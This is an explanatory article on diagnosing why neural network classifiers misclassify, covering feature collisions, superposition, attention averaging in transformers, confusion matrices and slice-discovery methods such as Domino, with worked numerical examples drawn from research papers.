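# Diagnosing why neural networks misclassify: how to find features that a network conflates

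## What does it mean for a network to conflate two inputs?

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, one label from a fixed list. It misclassifies an input when that label is wrong. Many of these errors are confusions between two things. For example, a network labels a photograph of a husky "wolf", as it would a photograph of a real wolf in the same pose, because at some step of the computation it represents the two photographs identically or almost identically. Diagnosing such an error means finding where this happens and what happened to the difference between the inputs. The remedy depends on the diagnosis, because retraining the last step of a network will not restore a distinction that an earlier step has erased.

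### Encoder and readout

A network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using weights learned in training, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results, called the layer's activations, form a vector, h, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, split a classifier into a "deep feature extractor" and a linear "decision layer". The more general words are encoder, for the part that turns an input into a representation, and readout, for whatever turns a representation into an answer. The vector that an encoder outputs as its summary of an input is an embedding. In the main image classifier that Wong and colleagues took apart, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes),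 the embedding has 2,048 numbers. The readout computes one score per class from them, called a logit:

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

Here w_c is the list of weights for class c and b_c is a constant. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit. Every logit is computed from the same 2,048 numbers, so if two photographs agree in all of them, the readout gives both the same logits and so the same answer.

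A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or water. In the simplest case, one number in the activation vector represents one feature. Researchers more often model a feature as a direction in activation space, partly because a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

We can choose where the encoder ends and the readout begins. For example, we can treat the first ten layers of a network as the encoder and everything after them as the readout. In a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, we can treat the part that processes the image as the encoder and the entire language model attached to it as the readout.

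A network conflates two inputs at a given layer when it represents them as alike although the task requires different answers. A readout conflates them when it gives them the same answer despite that requirement. A readout can conflate inputs that the layer distinguishes. For example, if the layer represents two inputs as (1, 0) and (1, 5) but the readout uses only the first number, the readout gives both the same answer. The claim that "the network confuses A with B" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer or the readout.

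### Why some merging is wanted

Whether a network is wrong to treat two inputs as the same depends on the task. Two photographs of one dog differ in almost every pixel, but a classifier that names the breed should treat them as the same. If the dog is on a leash in only one of the photographs, a classifier that detects leashes will get one of them wrong if it treats them as the same.

Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023) argue in *Feature Collapse* that patches of grass should get essentially identical representations however much their pixels differ. They studied this idea in a toy language task, small enough for proofs. The vocabulary had 1,200 words in three concepts (vegetable, dairy, meat), and a network had to sort 15-word sentences into 1,000 classes according to the sequence of concepts in them, so "butter" and "cheese" were interchangeable. After training, the words of one concept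 had nearly identical embeddings, and the network classified all test sentences correctly. When some words were much rarer than others and training examples were few, a network without a normalisation step gave frequent words longer embeddings than rare ones, and its accuracy fell to 45%. A network that normalised the embeddings merged the words properly and stayed at 100%. Merging accompanied correct classification of new sentences in this task, but the same embeddings would be a defect if the network had to tell whether a recipe contains butter or cheese.

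Something similar happens to whole images. Laurent and colleagues describe neural collapse, in which a well-trained classifier gives all training images of one class identical representations in its last layer. Nearly identical last-layer representations are therefore a sign of trouble only when the images' labels should differ.

### An exact collision

The clearest case of lost information is a collision, in which two different inputs get exactly the same representation. A very common nonlinear function, ReLU, produces collisions easily. It keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Take a layer that does nothing else, and give it two inputs:

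ReLU(1, −1) = (1, 0)

ReLU(1, −3) = (1, 0)

If a layer f gives the same output for two inputs a and b, so that f(a) = f(b), then g(f(a)) = g(f(b)) for any function g that the rest of the network computes. Using a larger readout on top of this layer, or training it for longer, cannot separate a from b, because the readout receives the same input in both cases. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* when they restrict their analysis to one layer, since a collision there propagates through all the layers after it.

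Near any given input, a ReLU layer acts as a linear map made up of its active neurons, the ones with positive output. If the input has n numbers and fewer than n neurons are active, the input can move in some direction without changing the output. In the example, n is 2 and only one neuron is active at (1, −1), so the second number can change from −1 to −3 without affecting the output. A layer with random weights needs more than two outputs per input number to avoid all such collisions, because although about half its neurons are active at any fixed input, it must also keep inputs apart where the fewest neurons are active. *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) proves that for large layers with Gaussian weights and no added constants, the probability of having no collisions jumps from zero to one at a threshold between 4 and 7 outputs per input number. Numerical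 estimates put the threshold near 6.7.

Trained weights are not random, and the worst direction may never occur in real data. Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, therefore treat information loss as depending on the weights, the added constants and the range of inputs together. Well-chosen weights can also preserve the input with only two outputs per input number. Xie points out that if a layer outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), subtracting the second block from the first gives back x.

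Many networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With one of these the example comes out differently:

(1, −1) + (1, 0) = (2, −1)

(1, −3) + (1, 0) = (2, −3)

The layer still merges the two inputs, but the skip connection carries the difference past it, so later layers can use that difference. Adding the skip connection can also erase a difference that the layer preserves. If the layer computes ReLU(−x) instead, it maps the inputs to (0, 1) and (0, 3), but adding the skip connection gives (1, 0) for both. To show that information is gone, one has to find the collision at a point that every route to the answer passes through.

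Exact collisions appear to be very rare in language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only language model, which predicts text from left to right, almost surely gives different prompts different representations at the last token, even though single components can merge inputs. The proof assumes smooth nonlinear functions, which excludes ReLU, and initial weights drawn from a continuous random distribution. Under these assumptions, the weight settings at which two given prompts collide form a set of zero volume, and gradient descent does not push a network into it. The paper also reports about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts, with no collisions. It does not settle whether the result holds for vision models. So when a language model of this kind treats two prompts alike, their last-token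 representations almost certainly still differ, and the remaining questions are how much they differ and whether anything downstream uses the difference.

### A near collision

The usual measure of how alike two representations are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

A network can tell two inputs apart even when the cosine similarity of their representations is close to 1. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The representations (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) have a cosine similarity of 1/√1.0001, or about 0.99995, which corresponds to an angle of roughly half a degree. Suppose the sign of the readout 100(h₂ − 0.005) decides the label, where h₂ is the second number in the representation. The readout is −0.5 for the first input and +0.5 for the second, so the two inputs get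 different labels.

A linear readout can perfectly distinguish two groups of representations only if they are linearly separable, meaning that there are weights w and a constant b such that w · h + b is positive for every h in one group and negative for every h in the other. Two distinct points are always linearly separable, but large groups may not be, since they can interleave so that no flat boundary divides them. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two vectors, so it can equal 1 for vectors that a linear readout separates easily. For example, (1, 0) and (2, 0) point in the same direction, but the readout h₁ − 1.5 is negative for the first and positive for the second.

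High similarity, then, does not prove that information is lost. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), which compares how image networks and language models arrange concepts in their representations, similarly concludes that poor separation in general is a reason to investigate further, and that classification may still be possible despite it.

The argument has a weak spot because the readout multiplies any noise by 100, along with the 0.01 difference between the two representations. Von Strauss (2025) proves in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that a finite set of inputs is certain to keep distinct representations as long as each representation moves by less than half the smallest distance between them, here 0.005. But even distinct representations can be hard to read out reliably. If h₂ carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, the readout picks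 the wrong sign about 16% of the time. With ten times as much noise, it is wrong 46% of the time, close to chance.

Rounding can turn a near collision into an exact one. Computers store activations with a limited number of bits, and engineers sometimes reduce that number to save memory. If the stored values run from −1 to 1, the rounding rule that von Strauss uses has steps of 2/255, or about 0.008, at 8 bits, so 0.01 rounds to one step and stays different from 0. At 4 bits the steps are 2/15, or about 0.13, so 0.01 rounds to 0. No readout that works from the rounded numbers can then distinguish the two values.

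Rounding can also make inputs collide in real models. When von Strauss rounded the stored activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model, to 8 bits, no two prompts in the test set collided. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding was crude because it used a single scale for each layer, so a few very large activations could make the steps coarse for all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, including one from the same Llama family, but they rounded the weights rather than the activations. A network with coarse weights can still produce finely graded activations.

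### Four kinds of error

Conflation in the encoder is only one cause of misclassification. Wong and colleagues found that their ImageNet classifier associated chain-link fences with the class "ballplayer". When they edited a fence into photographs from other classes, the classifier's answer could change to "ballplayer". A small invented model based on this example shows how the same error can have four different causes.

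The network mislabels a photograph of a spectator behind a fence as "ballplayer". Suppose it represents each photograph as two numbers, (u, f), where u is +1 for a baseball uniform and −1 for ordinary clothes, and f is 1 if there is a fence and 0 if there isn't. The network answers "ballplayer" when the readout's score is above zero.

| What went wrong | In the invented model | Observation that points to it |
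|---|---|---|
| The representation has lost the distinction | The encoder outputs u = 0 for all clothes, so player and spectator at the fence both become (0, 1) | No new readout trained on these representations tells players from spectators at the fence |
| The distinction is present but unused | The spectator is (−1, 1), and the score is f − 0.5 = +0.5 | A new readout succeeds, but changing u inside the network leaves the score where it was |
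| A misleading feature outweighs it | The spectator is (−1, 1), and the score is u + 3f = +2 | Changing u moves the score, and setting f to zero corrects the answer (the score becomes −1) |
| The label is wrong or ambiguous | The "spectator" is a player in a tracksuit | People who see the photograph without its label agree with the network, or disagree with one another |

Setting f to zero would also correct the answer in the model that gives u no weight, by lowering the score from +0.5 to −0.5. But the score would drop to −0.5 for every photograph, including those of players. We have to change u to distinguish a feature that the readout doesn't use from one that it uses too little.

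It is harder to show that a network has lost the information that distinguishes two inputs than to show that it has kept it. A probe is a new readout trained on the network's frozen representations. If a probe can separate players from spectators in examples it wasn't trained on, the representations contain that information. If it can't, the information may be gone, or the probe may have been too simple or had too few training examples. The loss is certain only when the two inputs produce identical vectors.

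Misleading features seem to be common, at least in one well-studied case. In 2021 Wong and colleagues retrained the readout of their ImageNet classifier so that each class depended on only 20 to 30 features, which lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. In over 30% of this model's errors, setting one feature to zero produced the correct label. They then showed people misclassified photographs of this kind, without labels, next to pictures of what the network's features respond to. In about 70% of cases, people agreed that the top feature for the network's wrong answer matched something in the photograph, and in 60% they thought it matched better than the top feature for the right answer.

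Some of the errors in that last figure may come from the labels. Wong and colleagues count any answer that differs from the dataset's label as an error, so when a photograph shows two objects but is labeled with only one, naming the other can count toward the 30% as a network failure. Someone has to look at the photographs to find these cases, because nothing inside the network reveals them. Ambiguity and lost distinctions can also coincide. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* reports that separation in representations weakens as a distinction becomes less clear to people, and that hateful and non-hateful text had nearly the same average representation in the language models it tested.

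Real errors are harder to sort cleanly than invented ones. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) sorts the errors of three vision-language models on a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Its categories include errors in which the right answer never appears inside the network, errors in which it appears but does not reach the output, and errors that follow the model's general bias towards "yes" or "no". Zhang applied each model's final readout to its middle layers. In 68% to 91% of errors, depending on the model, the correct answer ranked first in at least one of those layers.

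Breaking the errors down by type weakens the evidence that the models represented the distinction but failed to use it. When the model wrongly answered "no", the middle layers gave "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases, but when it wrongly answered "yes", they gave the correct "no" in fewer than 5%. Middle layers that tend towards "yes" whatever the picture shows would produce much the same pattern.

Zhang also tested whether the mid-network signal affects the answer, by copying activations from a run in which the model was right into a run in which it was wrong. Copying a whole layer's activations at one position corrected the answer in 0 of 50 pairs in one model, 0 of 44 in another and at most 1 of 50 in the third. However, the copying was unlikely to correct errors because Zhang paired each failing question with one whose correct answer was the opposite. On a yes/no benchmark, that is the same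 wrong answer the failing run had already given. The readings and the copying don't establish in how many of these errors the distinction is present but unused.

The order of the questions also matters. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) sorts the errors of vision-language models into failures to process the image and later failures to supply a fact about what it shows. A tree of successive decisions did better than a classifier that chose among five outcomes in one step, which mixed up neighbouring outcomes, such as a fact the model lacks and one it has but cannot recall.

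## Why do networks represent different inputs alike?

An encoder can represent two different inputs alike for at least four reasons. A layer may discard part of its input because of the way it computes. Training may remove a difference that didn't help with the task. Features may share directions, so that two of them together resemble a third. In a language model, attention may average a difference away. These mechanisms should cause errors on different kinds of input, so the inputs on which a network fails are a clue to the cause.

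### Directions that a layer discards

An inactive ReLU neuron outputs zero however far below zero its input falls. In *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (2019), Li, Zhang and Malik worked out how freely a layer's input can therefore vary without changing its activations. To match a chosen target's activations, another input must give each active neuron exactly the target's value, but it only has to keep the inputs to the inactive neurons at or below zero. Each active neuron therefore removes one dimension from the set of matching inputs, while each inactive neuron only limits the set on one side. If d numbers enter the layer and N of its neurons are active, with N smaller than d, the matching inputs generally form a region with at least d − N dimensions.

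That region can be very large. Li and colleagues tested a network that classifies handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels and the first layer has 256 neurons, so even with every neuron active, an image can vary along at least 528 dimensions without changing the layer's output. Starting from another image in the dataset, the researchers found five images that clearly don't look like 7s but whose first-layer activations nearly match those of a handwritten 7. They blended these five at random to make 2,000 more images, and the network labelled every one a 7 with a confidence of 1.0.

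The same thing happened in VGG-16, a much larger network trained on ImageNet. It gave all 2,000 blends from each region the target's label, with confidence between 0.963 and 0.996. Many of the differences in these images were fine-grained noise that people barely notice, so Li and colleagues repeated the search with images assembled from patches of real photographs. Starting from a photograph of a church, they found a region of images that the network classified as a cleaver, with a lower average confidence of 0.80. They argue that more training data generally can't remove such regions, because they come from the architecture, though it can change their size. Xie's threshold for random layers suggests that a layer with many more neurons than inputs can avoid them.

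Weights can discard information too, whatever nonlinear function follows them. Take a layer that only adds its two inputs. It maps (3, 1) and (2, 2) to the same number, 4, because the difference between them, (1, −1), adds up to zero. In general, if a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and φ is a direction for which Wφ = 0, then

W(x + φ) = Wx + Wφ = Wx

A layer with fewer outputs than inputs always has directions like φ. *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, 2026) counts them in widely used vision models. The first layer matters most here because no skip connection can carry the difference between inputs past it. The first layer has 576 such directions in DeiT-Tiny, 299 in AlexNet, 84 in ResNet-50, 13 in ViT-Base and none in VGG-16.

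We can check the largest of these numbers, 576, by hand. DeiT-Tiny is a small vision transformer that cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers per patch. Its first layer turns these into 192 numbers, and 768 − 192 = 576. These counts are per patch, and they carry over to the whole image only if the patches don't overlap, as in DeiT-Tiny. ResNet-50's patches do overlap, so a pattern that cancels in one patch may not cancel in the next, and 84 probably overstates how freely a whole image can vary. Even so, Ozbulak and colleagues show a visibly distorted photograph and report that ResNet-50 gives it exactly the same output as the original.

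Tools for finding errors can also miss a collision this early. Score-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the image regions that led to an answer, uses only the activations that the network computes from the image, so it gives both images the same heatmap. Ozbulak and colleagues also tried LPIPS, which measures image similarity using a network's features. It gave a distance of zero no matter how strong the distortion was, while a simple pixel comparison detected the distortion.

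Both teams constructed their images, and Ozbulak and colleagues leave open how often collisions happen among natural ones. I would expect few exact ones.

Two ordinary photographs differ in many directions, and the network represents them identically only if their whole difference lies in the directions it discards.

### Differences that training removes

A layer's shape sets the minimum number of directions it discards, but training affects which ones, and it can merge inputs even when the layer could keep them apart. For example, in the toy language task of Laurent and colleagues, where "butter" and "cheese" were interchangeable, each word's embedding had 100 numbers. After training, almost all the variation among the 1,200 words lay along two directions, with a spread of 34.9 and 34.7, against 0.001 along the next. The words had gathered at the three corners of a triangle, one corner for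 each concept.

A training step changes a word's embedding only through that word's effect on the classification score. "Butter" and "cheese" appear equally often and in the same positions of the same classes, so over many sentences training pushes their embeddings in the same direction, and nothing in the task pushes them apart. Laurent and colleagues call this feature collapse. They prove that if the task is sufficiently symmetric, words with the same role end up with identical representations in the limit of infinite data. With limited data some variation remained, and the embeddings had an average length of 1.41 with a spread of 0.13.

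A network can also fail because it merges too little and keeps a difference that the task has no use for. The network without normalisation gave common words longer embeddings than rare ones. This did no harm with 500 training sentences per class, and the network classified every test sentence correctly. With five per class, one position in a sentence might by chance get mostly common words, and another mostly rare ones. The readout then learned weights of different sizes for the two positions even when both stood for the same concept, so its accuracy fell to 45%.

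Feature collapse is different from neural collapse, though the two are easy to confuse. If a network is trained to classify photographs of cows and sheep standing on grass, feature collapse means that patches of grass get the same representation in both kinds of photograph, even though the labels differ. Neural collapse means that all the cow photographs get the same last-layer representation, whatever the cows are standing on, and that the representations of different classes point as far away from each other as possible. Much of the theory of neural collapse treats the last-layer representations as free variables, unconstrained by the earlier layers, so it doesn't model how the network represents parts of an input, such as a patch of grass.

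Either process could remove a distinction that someone later needs. A classifier that only has to label every breed "dog" does not need to distinguish the breeds in its last layer. But Laurent and colleagues' evidence comes from a linear network, with or without normalisation, on an artificial task. They use the grass to illustrate the idea, and they did not test whether the merged words caused errors on a second task.

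### Features that share directions

A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, so if it represents three features, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and it is hard to avoid in practice. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026) that ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers.

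Suppose that a layer represents three features by these directions:

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.8, 0.6)

When several features are present, the layer adds their directions. The readout scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with the representation and picks the one with the highest score.

| Features present | Representation | Score for a | Score for b | Score for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
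| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| b | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| c | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| a and b | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The readout identifies each feature correctly when it occurs alone. When a and b occur together, the readout chooses c even though c is absent, because a adds 0.8 to c's score and b adds 0.6. The cosine similarity between (1, 1) and c is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99, so by the usual measure this input is almost identical to one that contains c.

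Whether the layer has lost the distinction depends on which inputs can occur. If each feature is always either absent or fully present, the eight possible combinations give eight different points, and a better readout could tell a and b together from c alone. If features vary in strength, an input with a at strength 0.8 and b at strength 0.6 gives (0.8, 0.6), which is also the representation of c, so no readout can separate the two inputs.

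The readout matters even when two features share a single dimension. Suppose h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the nonnegative strengths of two features. If only one is present, ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂. If both are present at equal strength, h is zero and both seem absent. The scheme works well if the features are rare enough that they hardly ever coincide. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that as two such features become rarer, a ReLU readout can recover nearly all of their variation, while a linear readout leaves at least half of it unexplained.

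Researchers have mainly used adversarial examples to test whether this interference causes errors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it, without changing the correct answer. Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which each input contains evidence for k classes and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A small network compresses the input into m numbers and computes k scores from them. Because the correct label follows from simple sums, the researchers could check that changing an input had not changed its correct label. Raising k/m forces more classes to share each of the m numbers. The table gives the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly after a change of limited size.

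| Network | k/m = 1 | k/m = 2 | k/m = 3 | k/m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers (m = 2) | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five numbers (m = 5) | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The difficulty of having more classes can't be the whole explanation, because the network with ten classes in five dimensions stayed at 87.2%, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions fell to 11.1%. The researchers also forced one class to keep a direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's part of the input, as expected if attacks work through overlap.

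Another of their results is weaker evidence than it first appears. The changes that fooled the networks closely matched the directions the theory predicted, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. But in a linear network, the predicted direction is the one that shifts the scores fastest, so an attack that follows the gradient should find it whether or not features overlap.

The arrangement of features also affects whether different networks make the same mistakes. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks that started from different random weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of the attacks on one network worked on another. When the data had a strong pattern of which classes occurred together, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of the attacks on one worked on another.

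In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained a different toy model to store 100 features in 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 versions, varying how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. Networks store more features when features are rarer, and the networks that stored more were more vulnerable to small changes to their inputs. Vulnerability dipped once, where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, like f₁ and f₂ above.

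Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so this experiment alone can't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore also tested whether making networks more robust reduces superposition. They did this by training networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, and the resulting networks stored fewer features per dimension when features were equally rare. These networks were often more robust than their reduced superposition would suggest, so how the features overlap probably matters as well as how much.

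Evidence from real image classifiers is more mixed. Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition in ResNet18, so they compared robust and ordinary versions using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the robust versions' activations more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This measure is indirect, and something else about robust networks could make their activations easier to reconstruct.

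Stevinson and colleagues varied the overlap between class directions in the last layer of a real classifier by making the layer narrower. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with two to ten numbers in the layer just before the class scores. When an attack made a network classify a truck as a car, for example, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps predicted these changes in the other classes' scores well when the layer had two numbers (a correlation of 0.89) and poorly when it had ten (0.16).

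Widening the layer from two numbers to ten, however, did very little to protect the network. Accuracy on attacked images rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Under attack, the narrow network still correctly classified about 20% of the images it had originally got right, compared with about 15% for the wide network. Overlap in the last layer shaped how the attacks worked, but reducing it did not stop them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for this vulnerability, but that they have not shown it to be necessary.

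Adversarial examples are also a special case, since someone has searched for them. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for a link between superposition and confusions on unaltered images. They studied CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, whose image encoder many vision-language models use. They made 500 simple pictures of coloured shapes, using five shapes, six colours and five positions, and recorded which of these 16 features appeared in the pictures that activated each neuron most. One neuron, for instance, responded to both circles and squares.

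They then gave each pair of features an overlap score based on the 1,000 most selective neurons. Pairs with higher scores tended to lie closer together in CLIP's embeddings, and more of their pictures were closest to the wrong feature's average embedding. The authors call this "a weak correlation" and show it only in scatter plots, yet they call superposition "a key bottleneck" in their conclusion.

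Two features can get a high overlap score without sharing a single neuron, because the score adds up the shares of each neuron's response that go to either feature. A neuron that responds only to red counts as much towards the overlap of red and square as one that responds equally to both. Even shared neurons would not prove superposition because, as Shi and colleagues explain, directions at right angles can be spread over the same neurons. For example, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) use the same two neurons, but their dot product is zero, so neither feature interferes with the other. A strong correlation between overlap and confusions would also not show that overlap causes the confusions. Testing that would take an experiment that changes the overlap.

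### Differences that attention averages away

Language models can also lose the difference between two inputs when they average over many tokens (words or pieces of words). Most language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens by a step called attention. In a decoder-only model, attention computes a weighted average over each token and all the tokens before it, with positive weights that add up to 1. A skip connection then adds the token's own representation to this average. As a text gets longer, a single token contributes less to the average unless the model gives it a large weight.

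Suppose a model reads two texts, a 0 followed by 99 ones and a 0 followed by 100 ones, and gives every token equal weight. The averages at the last token are 99/100 = 0.99 and 100/101 ≈ 0.9901. The skip connection doesn't help distinguish the texts, because both end in a 1 and it adds the same value to each. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, whose steps just below 1 are 1/256, or about 0.004. In that format both averages round to 253/256, so the model can no longer use them to tell 99 ones from 100.

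*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. The proof compares a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more, and assumes that information about position fades to zero as the distance between tokens grows. The final representations of the two sequences then become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. The paper calls this representational collapse. It also reports measurements of such pairs in the last layer of Gemma 7B, an open language model, where the collapse occurs in practice at reasonable lengths.

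This is compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost never get identical representations. Two representations can keep getting closer without ever becoming equal, and once they are close enough, limited numerical precision makes them indistinguishable.

Barbero and colleagues describe a related problem that depends on a token's position. Information from an early token can reach the last position by many routes, through all the tokens in between, while a token near the end has few routes. Their tests of Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, fit this. They asked it for the first element of a sequence that started with a 0 and continued with ones, or the last element of a sequence of ones that ended with a 0. Finding the first element was considerably easier. When the 0 came last, the model began to answer "one" once the sequence reached a length of only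 about 300. Replacing the constant run of ones with alternating ones and zeros seemed to help.

A hint that the answer was not necessarily a 1 also helped significantly, and this result is hard to interpret. The hint doesn't give the position of the 0, so the improvement could mean that the model still had information about the 0 but had failed to use it. But the right answer was 0 in all these tests, so the hint may also have just made the model more likely to output 0.

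Gemini 1.5 made similar errors when asked to add up a series of ones, often answering 100 once the series had about 100 terms or more. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the model was roughly estimating the quantity and favoured 100 because it is a common number. The theorem can explain why a model confuses 140 ones with 141, but not why it would answer 100.

### Which errors to expect

If a layer discards some directions in its input, the errors should involve inputs that differ only along those directions, such as an image with and without a particular fine pattern. This is easy to check for the first layer by multiplying the difference between two inputs by the layer's weights. If the result is zero, every readout trained on top of that layer should fail to tell the two inputs apart.

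If a network conflates inputs because training removed the information that distinguishes them, its errors should depend on the training labels. A network trained to name animals may fail when someone reuses it to detect leashes, and a network trained on finer labels should do better. Lost information is a less natural explanation for confusing a husky with a wolf if the network was trained on labelled examples of both, because that training rewarded telling them apart. It could still be the explanation if another cue, such as snow in the background, was enough to classify most of the training photographs correctly.

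If superposition causes the errors, they should occur on unusual combinations of features, and the network should mistakenly detect a feature whose direction overlaps with those of the features present. Networks trained on the same data should also tend to make the same mistakes. If averaging is the cause, errors should become more common as inputs get longer and more repetitive, and most should involve exact counts or a single token that differs from the rest.

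Both explanations predict errors on combinations of features that rarely occur in training, because features in superposition are likely to interfere there and because training does little to preserve distinctions that rarely matter. Testing the features one at a time can help to separate the two explanations. If the network recognises a and b individually and wrongly detects c only when they occur together, interference is the more likely cause. If it can't distinguish a from c even when each occurs alone, training may never have separated them.

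## How are patterns found among misclassified examples?

Finding patterns among a network's errors means working out which errors belong together and what the examples in each group share. This is harder than collecting the errors, which only requires running the network on labelled examples and keeping the ones it gets wrong.

### What a confusion matrix shows

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true label and a column for each answer. Each cell counts the examples with that label and that answer. Here is an invented one for a network that classified 100 photographs of each of three animals:

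| True label | Answer "husky" | Answer "wolf" | Answer "malamute" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Wolf | 4 | 95 | 1 |
| Malamute | 12 | 3 | 85 |

The network labelled 15 huskies as wolves but only 4 wolves as huskies. We would expect this asymmetry if the encoder gave some huskies the same representation as wolves and the readout answered "wolf" for every animal with that representation. But a network that represents the two animals differently and has a readout biased towards "wolf" could produce the same counts.

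The matrix also can't show which property of the 15 huskies led to the error. They may all be standing in snow, or ten may be in snow and five photographed from behind. The counts would be the same in both cases because they depend only on the labels and the network's answers.

With many classes, the counts also become too small to be useful. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so its confusion matrix has 999,000 cells for errors, but its validation set has only 50 photographs per class, or 50,000 overall. Even if a network got every photograph wrong, about 95% of those cells would be empty. A cause that affects many classes may produce only one or two errors per cell, so the pattern is easy to miss.

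### What counts as a slice

A slice is a subgroup of the data that shares a describable property and on which a model does worse, such as photographs of huskies in snow. If someone has recorded which photographs contain snow, they can find the slice by counting the model's errors on photographs with and without it. Slice discovery is the harder task of finding slices without such records.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gave this task a formal definition. A method receives a trained classifier f and a set of labelled examples, and it returns functions that decide whether an example belongs to a slice. The classifier underperforms on a slice S if its expected loss is higher inside the slice than outside by more than a margin ε:

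E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S = 1] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S = 0] + ε

Here X is an input, Y is its label and ℓ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate. Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote the condition with accuracy instead of loss, which reverses the inequality. They used a margin of 10 percentage points for the networks they trained.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares the slice's error rate with that of all the data, rather than that of the data outside the slice. The choice makes little difference when the slice is small. If a slice makes up 5% of the data and has an error rate of 30%, against 10% elsewhere, the overall error rate is 11%, so the gap is 19 points instead of 20.

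The set of all misclassified examples satisfies the inequality, since its error rate is 100%, but its members may have nothing in common. A slice must therefore also be coherent, meaning that one understandable concept describes all its members.

Even a coherent group of errors can mislead, as Plumb, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022). Suppose a network correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for high error rates may return only the misclassified 10%, which may lead people to conclude that the network always fails on such photographs.

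### Grouping errors by appearance and outcome

Eyuboglu and colleagues also proposed Domino, a three-step method. It first embeds every example with CLIP, or with a similar model trained on medical data. CLIP is useful here because it embeds pictures and text in the same space.

Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the examples as if each came from one of several groups. For an example with embedding v, label y and network answer ŷ, it computes

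Σ_j P(S_j) · N(v; μ_j, C_j) · P(y | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ | S_j)^γ

P(S_j) is the share of examples in group j. N is a normal distribution with centre μ_j and spread C_j that describes where the group's embeddings lie. The last two factors are the frequencies of the label and the answer within the group. An iterative algorithm adjusts the groups to maximize the sum of the logarithms of the formula's values over all examples.

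The exponent γ controls how much the network's errors affect the grouping. At γ = 0, Domino groups examples only by their embeddings. If γ is very large, the groups depend mostly on the labels and the network's answers, so they resemble the cells of a confusion matrix. At intermediate values, a group contains examples that have similar embeddings and that the network tends to get wrong in the same way.

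In the third step, Domino describes the group in words. It averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest dot product with the result. For a group of huskies in snow, subtracting the average husky embedding should leave a vector that mostly represents snow.

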